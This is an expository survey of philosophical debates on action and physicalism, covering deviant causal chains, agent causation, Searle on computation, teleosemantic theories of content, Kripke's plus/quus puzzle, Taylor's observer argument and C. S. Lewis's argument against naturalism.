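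A case that Christopher Peacocke described in 1979 shows that a movement's sensitivity to intentions is not enough to make it an action. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from the state of his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's movements fit his intentions perfectly, and would have been different if he had intended something else. But John Bishop argued that the man is not in control, because the neurophysiologist alone decides how his body moves, even if her policy is to match his intentions.

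Intermediate steps in the brain can't by themselves stop a movement from being an action. Buckareff imagines a reliable device that replaces damaged tissue in someone's prefrontal cortex and lets him make decisions again. The device helps him act, because it has no aims of its own and works as a part of him.

Buckareff uses this contrast to reinterpret an example from the debate on free will. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who press a button just before Professor Plum starts deliberating whether to murder Ms White. The button makes his reasoning more selfish, which guarantees that he will decide to kill her. Pereboom thinks Plum is an agent but isn't free. Buckareff argues that Plum doesn't exercise agency in reaching this decision, because it comes about through the intentions of other people, as the movements do in Peacocke's case.

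His explanation relies on causal powers, which are dispositions such as a poison's power to kill. The powers at work in a process determine what kind of process it is. If someone who has swallowed poison receives an antidote, what would have been a poisoning becomes the neutralising of a poison. Similarly, an exercise of agency must begin with an intention that the agent forms in response to reasons, and the agent's own capacities must guide the process to the end. The neuroscientists add powers that are not Plum's, so the process no longer counts as Plum deciding. It makes no difference whether the process is deterministic.

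Buckareff takes agents to be functionally integrated systems of objects and their powers, so a physicalist can accept the account as long as all the powers are physical or fixed by what is physical. But the account requires a way to tell which powers belong to the agent, and Plum is a difficult case. Pereboom points out that hearing that the home team lost can also make people more selfish for a while, and they remain agents. Buckareff answers that the neuroscientists, unlike the news, aim at an outcome and guide Plum's reasoning towards it. That reply is less convincing if, as Pereboom also imagines, the manipulator is a machine that came into existence by chance. Buckareff could still say that the machine is not a part of Plum, but then he has to distinguish it from the helpful device by functional integration alone.

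### Guidance without a special history

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that an action differs from a mere movement in that the agent guides it while it is happening. He thought causal theorists were wrong to look for the difference in what happened before the movement. An agent can guide a movement without doing anything. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and leave the controls alone, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready to intervene. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) goes further and recommends that philosophers stop trying to defend causal theories against deviant causal chains and start from the idea that control identifies agency.

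The guidance account handles the climber well, since he does not guide his hand as it opens. It also covers animals. A spider moves its legs when it walks, but if a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls, the legs move without the spider moving them. Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast as between raising an arm and having someone else lift it, so an account of action should not rely on concepts that don't apply to spiders. Intention may not be such a concept, though. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of university lecture slides, asks whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions and refers students to research on spider cognition. If spiders do have intentions, a causal theorist can also account for the spider's walk.

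Frankfurt called a movement purposive if its course adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. A physical system can clearly have this property, and readiness to intervene is presumably a physical disposition too. But some movements with this property are not actions. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, and a mechanism in the body controls how much, but the person does not widen them. Frankfurt therefore required that the agent, and not just some mechanism inside the agent, guide the movement, but he said little about how the two differ. Later philosophers have used guidance to explain habitual and automatic actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in their versions and recommends a return to Anscombe.

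### The agent who disappears

The case of the pupils raises a more general worry. If everything that leads to a movement is an event inside a person, it is not obvious that the person does anything. Melden had complained that someone whose desires cause his movements is a "helpless victim" of what goes on in him. David Velleman developed the worry in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). On the standard causal story, desires and beliefs cause an intention, which causes a movement, and the person seems to be only the place where this happens.

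In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his replies become sharper and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened weeks earlier into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his replies sharper. His desires caused a decision and the decision caused his behaviour, but he may feel that the resolution produced the behaviour without his taking part. Repairs for deviant causal chains don't obviously help, because the resolution could have guided everything he said and been sensitive to everything his friend said.

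Agent causalists conclude that the person must be a cause in her own right. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that only a being with understanding and will can be a cause in the strict sense, and that such a being has the power to do something only if it also has the power not to do it. Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in 1964. When a man moves a stone with a stick, his hand moves the stick and the stick moves the stone. Chisholm held that the man himself starts this chain by causing something to happen in his brain, and that no earlier event causes him to do so. He conceded that this involves "somewhat far-reaching assumptions about the self".

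Davidson objected to agent causation with a dilemma about simple actions, such as moving a finger. The agent's causing of the action either is a separate, earlier event or it isn't. If it is, and that event is an action, then moving the finger was not the simple action after all. If the earlier event is not an action, we have explained acting by something more obscure, which is causing something without acting. If there is no separate event, "she caused it" adds nothing to "she did it". An agent causalist can accept this last option and say that causing by an agent is basic and has no further explanation. This position is consistent, but it leaves open which physical systems have the power.

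Agent causation does not require a soul, since the agent might be a living body. But physicalism is false if the physical facts do not determine what that body causes as an agent, and if they do, events among the body's parts seem to be enough to explain the movement. Pereboom also objects that if agents settle what happens independently of physical laws, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to match, over the long run, the probabilities those laws set.

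In *Rethinking Agent Causation*, Martinez (2024) argues that this objection overstates the evidence from physics, and that agent causation is compatible with some theories on which events do all the causing. For instance, if an event is an object's having a property at a time, as Kim held, then the event of a woman's wanting a taxi includes the woman. This would make agent causation easier for a physicalist to accept, but only by making it much more like the view that only events are causes.

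Velleman kept to the standard story and looked for a mental state that could play the agent's part, which is to weigh competing motives and side with one of them. This state can't be a motive that the person could stand back from and reject, since the agent is whoever does the standing back. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons, which adds its force to whichever motive seems to provide the strongest reason. Someone who asks whether there is a reason to act on this desire is already moved by it. In the quarrel, the man's resolution took effect without this desire contributing to it. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman connects acting for reasons with the idea that action has a constitutive aim, which determines what counts as success in action as such.

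A desire to act in accordance with reasons is as compatible with physicalism as any other desire. The reduction is doubtful, though, because the desire seems to presuppose an awareness that something counts in favour of an action, and Hussain questions whether Velleman has explained that awareness in simpler terms. A spider presumably lacks this desire, so Velleman's proposal covers at most action that involves deliberation.

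In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby argues that we should recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits and stop looking for her amid the workings of the mind. *Über das Problem des Handelns* (2013) similarly opposes dividing an action into causally related inner and outer parts. A physicalist who thinks only that the physical facts fix everything else can agree with both, but has to give up explaining action as a combination of simpler events.

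Other event-causal theorists reply that the agent does not disappear from their account. When a ball's motion causes a window to break, the ball still breaks the window. Similarly, when a woman's desire and intention cause her arm to rise in the right way, she raises her arm, because raising it consists in such causation. As Davidson told Melden, a cause need not have an agent, and the causes here are her own reasons. This is a good answer to the general worry that an account in terms of events leaves out people, although it still depends on what the right way is. The quarrel needs a further answer, because the resolution was the man's own and he still seems not to have acted on it. Davidson's point about descriptions helps here. The man intentionally answered his friend, so speaking sharply was something he did, even if he did not intentionally end the friendship.

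## Arguments on how a physical state can be a judgement

Causal theories of action explain a raised arm partly by beliefs, such as the belief that a taxi is coming. A physicalist therefore has to explain how a brain state can be a belief or a judgement. The explanation has to cover how people move from one judgement to another for reasons, as when someone who thinks that the taxi is at the front door or the back door finds that it is not at the front and concludes that it is at the back. It also has to cover how judgements can be about things, such as taxis and doors, and can be wrong about them.

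### How a mechanism can reason

The conclusion about the back door follows because of the form of the premises. Every argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B" is valid, so someone could draw the right conclusion from the shapes of the sentences without knowing what they mean. Proof theory, a branch of mathematical logic, showed more generally that relations between the forms of sentences can, within certain limits, mirror the relations between their meanings (Searle, 1990, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*). A machine that responds only to form can therefore get from truths to further truths.

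Suppose a device hails taxis by raising a mechanical arm. One sensor puts 4 volts on a wire when a taxi is approaching and 7 volts when none is. A second sensor puts 4 volts on another wire when the device's owner is waiting at the kerb and 7 volts when the owner is not. Both wires lead to a gate whose output is 4 volts only if both inputs are 4 volts, and an output of 4 volts raises the arm.

| Taxi wire | Owner wire | Output | Arm |
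|---|---|---|---|
| 4 V | 4 V | 4 V | up |
| 4 V | 7 V | 7 V | down |
| 7 V | 4 V | 7 V | down |
| 7 V | 7 V | 7 V | down |

If 4 volts stands for "true", this is the truth table for "and". Each row describes an ordinary electrical effect, but each output is also the logically correct one. With a second kind of gate for "not", engineers can build a circuit for any truth table. If they add memory, they can build a machine that does long division.

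The gate's output depends on its inputs, unlike the output of the machine that prints random syllogisms. So a purely physical process can be sensitive to premises in the way reasoning seems to require.

Searle objects that computation is not a physical process in the sense that photosynthesis is. Whether something is a carburettor depends on the physical effects it produces, whereas whether something is a computer depends on whether someone can treat its states as 0s and 1s. Searle takes the example of gates that use 4 and 7 volts from Ned Block. Block thought that the assignment of digits to voltages was conventional and that an equivalent gate could be made of cats, mice and cheese. In the taxi circuit, for example, if 7 volts stands for "true" instead, the same table is the truth table for "or", because the output is 7 volts whenever at least one input is. Searle concludes that "syntax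 is not intrinsic to physics", and that a brain computes only relative to someone who interprets it.

Searle also claimed that a big enough wall implements any program, though he conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably avoid this result. Preston distinguishes this argument from Searle's argument about observers and notes that Searle considered the latter more fundamental.

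But the choice between "and" and "or" matters less once the circuit has sensors and an arm. If 7 volts means "true", then 7 volts on the first wire means that no taxi is coming, on the second that the owner is not there, and at the output that the arm stays down. The circuit then computes "no taxi or no owner, so arm down". This is logically equivalent to "taxi and owner, so arm up", and both interpretations therefore describe the same behavior in every case.

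This reply assumes that the states of the wires are about taxis and owners, and Searle could say that this is also someone's interpretation. His better-known Chinese Room argument is that a person could follow a program for Chinese using only the shapes of the symbols, without understanding a word. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes that argument, about whether symbols are enough for meaning, from his later one, about whether a machine has symbols at all. A physicalist can concede that symbols aren't enough for meaning and still hold that brains reason mechanically, provided that something other than an interpreter makes their states about taxis. Interpretation can't explain every case, because an interpreter's own thoughts have to be about something too.

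### States that mean what causes them

The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever reliably causes it. If cats, and only cats, cause a certain brain state, then that state is about cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls a basic version the crude causal theory and explains why it fails. If someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat, the paper has caused the state. On this theory, the state therefore means "cat or crumpled paper", and she has not made a mistake. Likewise, the state of the thermostat with a lit match under it would mean "warm room or nearby match", which is true. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arises without error, as when talk of a friend's childhood dog makes someone think of her own childhood cat.

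One could say that a state means whatever causes it under good conditions, which would exclude a piece of paper mistaken for a cat from the corner of an eye. But the conditions must be specified without mentioning anything mental, such as whether the person is paying attention, or the theory explains one thought by another. Fred Dretske's 1981 account has a related difficulty. On this account, a state indicates a cat if, given certain background conditions, the probability that a cat is there is 1 whenever the state occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in this sense, but it would stop doing so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels started ringing them. A state that indicates a cat can't occur under the background conditions without a cat, whereas a judgement can be false.

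Roderick Chisholm argued that no physical relation could explain why a thought is about something, because water can't stream down a hill that doesn't exist, while a person can hope to meet a unicorn. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) points out that this differs from the problem of error, since a false belief may be about something real. A physicalist can suggest that people build the idea of a unicorn from ideas of horses and horns, but this only helps if the simpler ideas get their content in some other way.

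### States with a function

Biologists already have a notion of function that allows for failure. The pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, and a diseased gland still has that function when it can't secrete any. On the most popular account among teleosemanticists, the gland has this function because natural selection favoured such glands for secreting melatonin. Similarly, hearts have the function of pumping blood but not of making a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce.

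Teleosemantics explains a state's content by its function. In Dretske's later version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It gets this function when selection or learning gives it control over some movement because it indicated something. If it later occurs without that thing, it misrepresents. Dretske's example is a kind of ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets that pull it towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where it thrives. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims up to its death. Dretske saw that whether the magnets have misrepresented anything depends on their function. They have if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

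Most of the debate has used frogs as its example. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, whether it is a fly or a pellet thrown by an experimenter. Whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on what its visual state means.

Ruth Millikan's answer is "frog food". She looks at the systems that use the state, such as the one that controls the tongue, and asks what had to be true for them to do their job on the occasions that explain why selection preserved them. Frogs ate only when there was food where they snapped, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. Karen Neander's answer is "something small, dark and moving". A frog's visual system can't respond to how nutritious something is, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On her view the frog sees the pellet correctly, though snapping at it does the frog no good. A frog can still misrepresent, as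 when one with brain damage tries to catch the experimenter's hand. Some earlier writers had assumed the content must be "fly" or "frog food" because they thought the frog could not otherwise be wrong. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers as "small, dark, moving food".

Fodor thought this disagreement was fatal to teleosemantics. He argued that if flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, so it is up to us which one we say the detector has the function of detecting. The usual reply is that hearts thump whenever they pump, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts. This reply is correct, but it doesn't decide between Millikan and Neander. Frogs got food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the detecting and the food explain why frogs have the detector.

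Paul Pietroski invented a case in which Millikan's answer seems worse. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, but a mutation lets some of them detect red. Those kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at red things while predators called snorf hunt in the valley. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in them means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run to join them. Millikan accepts the result, and points out that a tortoise could hardly think about food if its states could only be about visible properties. The case matters for agency because what the kimu do intentionally depends on whether they climb to see red or to escape the snorf.

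*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses whether the activity of certain neurons in a frog represents prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. David Papineau thinks that the states of a creature without separate beliefs and desires may have no determinate content. Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance treats attributing beliefs as a way of predicting behaviour, is also untroubled by indeterminacy. This may be acceptable for frogs, but the paper warns that we would probably also have to accept indeterminacy for many unconscious states in human brains, to which cognitive scientists assign definite contents.

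Dretske at one time required that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can learn to recognise food by sight, smell or the sound of a bell, its state is better seen as having the function of indicating food than of indicating any fixed list of signals. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so its list of signals is then complete. Dretske could reply that what matters is what the creature could have learned, and this at least explains why content seems more definite in people than in frogs.

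People also make judgements about things that had no effect on their ancestors' survival, such as taxis. Most teleosemanticists say that learning can also select states, by strengthening those that lead to success. This could explain how a state comes to be about taxis, but it is less clear how learning could explain thoughts about democracy, quarks or tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but adds that every other naturalistic theory of content has the same problem.

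### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no thoughts. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident to form a body physically identical to his own. This Swampman would talk, recognise Davidson's friends and walk to Davidson's house. But on a teleological theory no part of him has a function, so he has no beliefs or desires. If he raised his arm as a taxi approached, the causal theory of action would imply that he had not acted.

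Many philosophers find it incredible that Swampman would have no beliefs. Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard accidentally creates a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle on its "gas gauge" does not respond to the fuel in its "tank". Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, though people would be tempted to say it is. Dretske thought that an appearance of thought could mislead people in the same way. Millikan and Neander compare the theory to the discovery that water is H2O. A liquid with a different molecular structure would not be water even if everyone took it for water, and likewise Swampman would not have beliefs even if everyone thought he did. The theory should be judged by how well it explains the thoughts of real creatures.

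This is a fair reply to a bare intuition, but the case also raises the problem of mental causation again. Davidson and Swampman would move in exactly the same ways, so it is hard to see what difference the content of Davidson's beliefs makes to his movements. Fodor argued that scientists should classify states by their causal powers, and so should group Davidson's beliefs with their copies in Swampman. Defenders of teleosemantics answer that biologists often classify things by their history, since a kidney that has stopped working is still a kidney. Dretske's theory suggests the better answer that content explains why a brain state controls a movement in the first place. Davidson's arm goes up when he sees a taxi because similar states helped him to catch taxis before, whereas Swampman has no such history to explain why his arm goes up.

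Teleosemantics allows physically identical bodies to have different beliefs because their histories differ. This is compatible with physicalism because those histories are physical, so mental facts can still supervene on physical facts, including past ones.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a more general difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

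x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, and if she wants to use the word as she did before, she should answer 5. Every answer she has ever given fits both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic's challenge is to find any fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus. Even a fact that only someone with complete knowledge of her mind and behaviour could know would count, so the sceptic isn't accusing her of having a bad memory. If there is no such fact, there is no fact about what anyone means or thinks. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and did not endorse it.

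She might say she had learned a rule: count out one group, count out another, then count them together. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant something that gives the same result as counting only for groups smaller than 57.

According to the dispositional answer, she meant plus because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. This distinguishes plus from quus in the original example. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. The dispositional answer also has trouble with mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry is disposed to answer 115 to 68 + 57. On a simple dispositional theory, she means some other function and has computed it correctly, so the theory can't count her answer as an error, which was also a problem for the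 crude causal theory. Kripke also objected that a disposition determines what she will say, not what she ought to say. Philosophers dispute whether meaning creates obligations, but almost all agree that it must determine which answers are correct.

The functional answer appeals to what some mechanism in a person is for. This is no improvement if a mechanism's function is just the causal role it actually plays, because a mechanism that fails to carry when adding would then not have the function of carrying. On the teleological notion of function, a mechanism can have the function of carrying and still fail to carry, so the person who forgets to carry is wrong.

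The sceptic will reply that her teachers only corrected sums of numbers below 57, so they would have encouraged a mechanism for quus just as much. But they encouraged the mechanism she has. If she adds 68 and 57 column by column, she works out that 8 + 7 is 15, writes 5 and carries 1, and then works out that 6 + 5 + 1 is 12. She has done all these steps before. A mechanism for quus would also have to check whether either number was 57 or more, and if hers does not, learning cannot have favoured it for making that check. This argument has the same structure as Neander's about the frog, and it seems to answer the sceptic for numbers that people can add.

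This account works less well for enormous numbers, because every physical adder eventually wears out or runs out of memory. We can say that an adder would continue to give sums if it had unlimited memory and never broke down, but the sceptic can ask why that imaginary extension preserves its function better than one that gives quums. Kripke also rejected the suggestion that a person embodies an adding machine. A physicalist could accept that nothing determines what "plus" means for numbers nobody could use, but would then have to give up the ordinary view that addition has one correct answer for every pair of numbers.

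Dualists do not obviously have a better account of meaning. Kripke also rejected the views that meaning addition by "plus" is a distinctive experience or a primitive state that cannot be explained further. A feeling that accompanies the word "plus" does not obviously determine the answer to 68 + 57 any more than a brain state does.

### Judgement and experience

Some dualists agree that judging has a physical explanation. David Chalmers is a property dualist about conscious experience, but he expects that physical processes can explain human behaviour, including what people say about consciousness. The explanation would also cover phenomenal judgements, which are judgements about one's own experience, such as "I am in pain" or "no brain process could be this feeling". What he calls the meta-problem of consciousness is the task of explaining why people find consciousness so puzzling, which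 he thinks is in principle much easier than explaining experience itself.

If brain processes fully explain why Chalmers says that experience is not physical, he would apparently say so even if it were physical, which seems to weaken the case for dualism. Closer To Truth's *meta problem of consciousness* quotes Keith Frankish, who thinks that consciousness as dualists conceive it is an illusion and concludes that the meta-problem is simply the problem of consciousness. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, welcomes Chalmers's view that explaining these intuitions is the key to a satisfactory account of consciousness. Chalmers can reply that having an experience justifies the belief that one has it, whether or not the experience caused the belief. But he still would not need anything non-physical to explain why people say what they do.

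Phenomenal-intentionality theorists hold that such an explanation leaves out what makes something a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines phenomenal intentionality as aboutness that consists in conscious experience. On the most widely held version of the theory, every state that is about something either has this kind of intentionality or depends partly on states that do. If this is right, and a frog or a robot has no experiences, its states are not about anything in their own right. The encyclopedia counts Chalmers among the supporters of this version or something close to it. So he may think physical processes explain why someone says "I am in pain" but not, on their own, why she is making a judgement about pain.

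One argument for the theory is that we don't seem able to conceive of someone experiencing red without representing redness, but we can easily conceive of a state that red things cause and that represents nothing. Woodward, a critic of causal and functional theories, says that causal relations alone cannot make a state about anything. Being able to conceive of a state with the causes but no representation is weak evidence, though, because people could once conceive of water without H2O.

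Another argument for the theory that experience determines the content of thought starts from Kripke's challenge. People think determinately about plus, so if no physical fact determines this, experience must. This argument leads to dualism, because if all the physical facts together leave content open and experience settles it, experience is something over and above the physical. Adam Pautz, who supports the theory, objects to the argument partly for this reason. The theory itself doesn't imply dualism, since experience might turn out to be physical.

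The argument also requires that thinking about plus feel different from thinking about quus. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defend the general idea with the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They think that understanding it one way feels different from understanding it the other way, though the words are the same. Robert Wilson tried a similar experiment on himself. He thought that George Bush was President and had images of one of Bush's speeches, then wandered around the room and had the same thought again with no distinctive experience. If he was right, thoughts with the same content needn't feel the same, though a defender can say that several different experiences could each determine the same content.

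Beliefs that a person isn't currently thinking about are harder to explain. A woman who raises her arm for a taxi believes that taxis stop for raised arms, but she may not consciously think so. Searle holds that such a belief gets its content from a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Christopher Peacocke's work suggests a counterexample. A man may sincerely think to himself that women are as capable as men, yet treat them as less capable, and it is natural to say that he unconsciously believes the opposite. Galen Strawson denies that having a belief is being in a state with content at all. His view would require revising the causal theory of action, on which the woman's belief causes her movement because of its content.

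## The argument that physics presupposes agents who do experiments

People believe physics largely because its predictions have held up in experiments, and an experiment needs someone to carry it out and read the result. Jessica Taylor, who writes on decision theory and the philosophy of science, uses this to challenge physicalists, arguing that if physicalism can't account for whoever does the experiments, it can't account for the evidence in its favour either.

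### Taylor's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The reason to believe physics is that it predicts the results of experiments.
2. Those results are a reason to believe it only for someone, or something, that can do experiments and observe how they turn out.
3. Whatever can do this is, in a sense, an agent.
4. Physicalists who want good grounds for their view must therefore be able to say what such an agent is.
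5. If they cannot, physicalism undermines its own support.

Taylor allows that the agent might be a social process rather than a single person. She claims only that puzzles like this one are hard enough to cast doubt on many versions of physicalism, not that physicalism is false.

The natural reply is to identify observations with something physical, such as the signals that a certain brain region processes. Taylor asks why those signals count as observations, that is, as something that gives a person reason to believe a theory. A physicalist might answer that physics and neuroscience have shown that they do. Taylor calls this circular, because it relies on observations to establish what observations are.

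This need not be a serious problem, because people can trust an observation before knowing what it physically is. Similarly, they knew a good deal about water before chemists discovered that it was H2O. Taylor uses the water example herself to argue that philosophers need to be able to talk about things that have no physical definition yet. She seems right, but the example also helps physicalists, who can start by trusting observations, as everyone does, and find out later what observations are. Their findings can even correct the starting point. For example, physiologists discovered that each eye has a blind spot, although people don't notice a gap in what they see. Still, physicalists who argue this way have promised an account of observers, and Taylor can fairly ask them to provide it.

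Taylor thinks functionalism may be the best account available, but doubts that it works. A hammer is something you can swing to apply a lot of force at once, whatever it is made of. This definition refers to a possible user, so an ordinary hammer wouldn't meet it for someone without arms. Taylor asks who is using the mind if functions such as observing and planning define it in the same way. One reader objected that she was conflating two meanings of "function": serving someone's purposes, and having a role that different materials could fill. She replied that she wasn't denying there could be functions without users, but that someone would have to explain them. Natural selection at least partly explains them, since it gives hearts a function although nobody uses a heart the way a carpenter uses a hammer.

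### Whether recording devices are enough

The same reader suggested that automatic recording devices are enough for most of physics. Taylor answered that a physicalist then has to say what makes something a recording device. A rock could count as one, since events leave marks on it, but the marks don't contribute to anyone's theory unless something else observes the rock.

The reader's suggestion does show that nobody needs to be conscious of a result at the moment of measurement. A camera can photograph lightning all night while everyone is asleep. But the photographs support a theory only once something compares them with what the theory predicted. A geologist can use the scratches on a rock as a record of where a glacier went. Neither the camera nor the rock is a recorder in Taylor's sense on its own, because that depends on what happens to the record afterwards. The whole arrangement,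 including whatever compares the record with the theory, could still be physical.

Step 3 might also seem too strong, because astronomers can't move stars, and a system that only received data could still check its predictions against that data. Taylor writes only that observers perhaps need to be active. The case for active observers is stronger for learning about causes, because pushing a barometer's needle down is a quicker way to find out whether it causes storms than watching it.

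### Starting from the agent

Taylor proposes starting with an agent that can observe, think and act, and defining causes and laws by what that agent could test. This reverses the usual order of explanation. Many theorists start with physics, use it to work out what the consequences of an action would be, and then define an agent as something that chooses actions for their consequences.

The simplest claim of this kind is "If I take action A, I will observe O". If this is false, the agent can find out by taking action A. A causal claim, such as that striking a match will light it, works the same way for an agent that can strike the match.

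A law of physics takes more equipment. Suppose that the agent chooses a height h₀ and drops an object from it. A camera records the object's height every millisecond, to the nearest millimetre, and the agent reads the printout. If gravity is constant, then until the object lands its height after a time t is

h(t) = h₀ − ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A printout that departs from this formula refutes the law. But the agent can test only a limited law in this way, one about the heights it can choose and the precision of its camera. It can't test whether the law holds everywhere.

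Taylor applies the same method to the agent itself. An agent might suspect that it runs on a certain computer, with a camera for input and a motor for output. It can refute this if it ever observes or does something and then finds that the computer's records for that time show something different. (It can't refute it by looking up its next action and doing the opposite, because it can't know its own choice before making it.)

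This raises the problem of exclusion again, since both the agent's decision and the computer's output seem to cause the motor to turn. Taylor replies that the two don't conflict. The agent could build a circuit in advance that overrides the computer at a chosen moment. If it does, the earlier decision causes the movement; otherwise, the later decision does. But this only shows that an earlier decision doesn't compete with a later one. The exclusion argument is about a decision and the physical state that underlies it at the same moment, so Taylor would still need one of the replies that other philosophers have given.

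Taylor's account of causation resembles Woodward's interventionism, but for Woodward an intervention need not be anyone's action. A falling branch that knocked the barometer's needle down would count. Defining causes by what agents can test makes it harder to understand causes that operated before there were any agents. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane would have found this unacceptable, because part of what he meant by calling himself a materialist was that events occurred before there were any minds to perceive them (*Why I am a Materialist*, 1940). Taylor can reply that people now make conjectures about those events and test the conjectures against the traces the events left. She also allows agents to believe in things they can't test. But it would be odd if an early star's heating of its planets consisted even partly in what agents can do. Agents' abilities seem to explain how we find out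 about causes, not what causes are.

Taylor's critics made a more general objection of this kind. One pointed out that "fundamental" has more than one meaning. Agents may come first when we explain why anyone should believe physics, without being among the basic ingredients of the world. Similarly, people learned about temperature by using thermometers, though thermometers are not part of what heat is. Taylor replied that "fundamental entity" is itself an expression people use to refer to something, and that people always refer to things from their own position, as in "the dog over there". The critic doubted that this was true of all expressions, for example those that refer to whole classes of things. Even if it is, it seems to show only that the expressions depend on the speaker's position, not that the things they refer to do.

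Another reader asked Taylor to imagine intelligent creatures evolving in a very large Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The creatures would talk about their surroundings, look into their own minds and make decisions, and some might insist that rules about cells could never explain all this. Someone watching from outside could see that the rules did explain it. The reader asked why we should think we are any different.

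Taylor answered that the watcher sees only which cells are on at each step. To find creatures in the grid, or what their words refer to, the watcher has to bring in concepts such as agent and reference and judge how well they fit the patterns of cells. However, she agreed that a neutral description, shared by the watcher and the creatures, shouldn't treat either as special unless they differed in some important way. This concedes most of what physicalists want, since the grid contains nothing except cells, but physicalists still have to say which patterns of cells are agents.

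### Older arguments that physicalism defeats itself

Philosophers have made similar arguments since ancient times. Epicurus said that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity can't criticise a person who disagrees, because the disagreement also happens by necessity. In 1932 Haldane, who was not yet a materialist, wrote that if his opinions resulted from chemical processes in his brain, they were determined by the laws of chemistry, not logic.

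C. S. Lewis developed the idea in *Miracles* (1947; republished online by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). He compared two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In one, the man has often seen the dog muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. In the other, the dog is black and a black dog bit him when he was a child. The second explanation discredits his belief. Lewis drew the general rule that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. He thought naturalism, the view that nothing exists outside nature, implies that all thoughts have such causes. Naturalism would then discredit every thought, including the thought that naturalism is true.

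Elizabeth Anscombe criticised this argument at a meeting of Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. According to Smilde's *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (2011), she objected that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. Being bitten as a child is an irrational cause of believing that a dog is dangerous, because it tends to produce unreasonable beliefs. The firing of a neuron is non-rational, and learning that neurons were involved in a belief is no reason to doubt it. According to Internet Infidels, her main point was that one process can be both a series of natural causes and a logical argument. Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh, in *Critical Reread of a Debate*, add that she accused Lewis of failing to distinguish different kinds of "full" explanation. For example, we could know every brain event that led someone to a conclusion and still not know whether the premises support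 it.

Lewis accepted the distinction between irrational and non-rational causes and rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. The new version relies on two senses of "because". The word introduces a cause in "the road is wet because it rained" and a ground for belief in "it must have rained, because the road is wet". Van Inwagen (2011), in *C. S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism*, takes the revised argument to be that if naturalism is true, none of our beliefs is based on reasoning. Leadership U's *Lewis on Naturalism* reconstructs the argument with the premise that our inferences aren't generally reasonable if rational grounds have no causal influence on them.

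That premise is plausible, but the argument also needs the claim that rational grounds have no influence if naturalism is true. This is the exclusion argument applied to reasons, and physicalists can give the same replies. In the device that hails taxis, the arm would have stayed down if the voltage standing for "a taxi is coming" had been different. So the state that carries a premise can make a difference to the conclusion. Anscombe thought the new version was better, but wrote in 1981 that nobody had yet explained how the grounds for a belief are connected with someone's coming to believe it. The circuit suggests how they might be connected, provided that its states are about taxis.

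Lewis also considered the suggestion that natural selection has made human reasoning reliable, because creatures with truer thoughts survive more often. He replied that anyone who argues from the usefulness of thoughts to their truth is already trusting inference. He was right, but he also thought that every argument for or against the validity of reasoning relies on inference, and that everyone has to begin by trusting it. If so, naturalists can begin there too, and then use inference to explain how people came to be able to reason. They can give the same reply to Taylor's charge of circularity.

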